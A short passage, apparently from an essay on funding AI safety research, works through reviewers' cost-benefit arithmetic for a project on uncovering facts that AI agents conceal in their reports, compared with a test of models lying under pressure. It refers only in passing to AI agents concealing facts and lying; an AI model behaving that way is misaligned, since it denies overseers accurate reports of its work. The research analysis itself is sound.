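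The two reviewers could also look more closely at what companies are doing. The capability gain of 0.5 assumes that companies would have produced half of a total gain of 1 anyway. If the true share is 90%, the grant's added gain falls to 0.1, and the project is worth 3.8 even when X is 12. OpenAI's work on confessions suggests that the share could be high for agents' reports. If the companies' work would also uncover concealed facts, the reviewers would then have to lower the safety benefit. Even if that halved the benefit to 2.5, the project would be worth 1.3 to the cautious reviewer, more than the test of lying under pressure.
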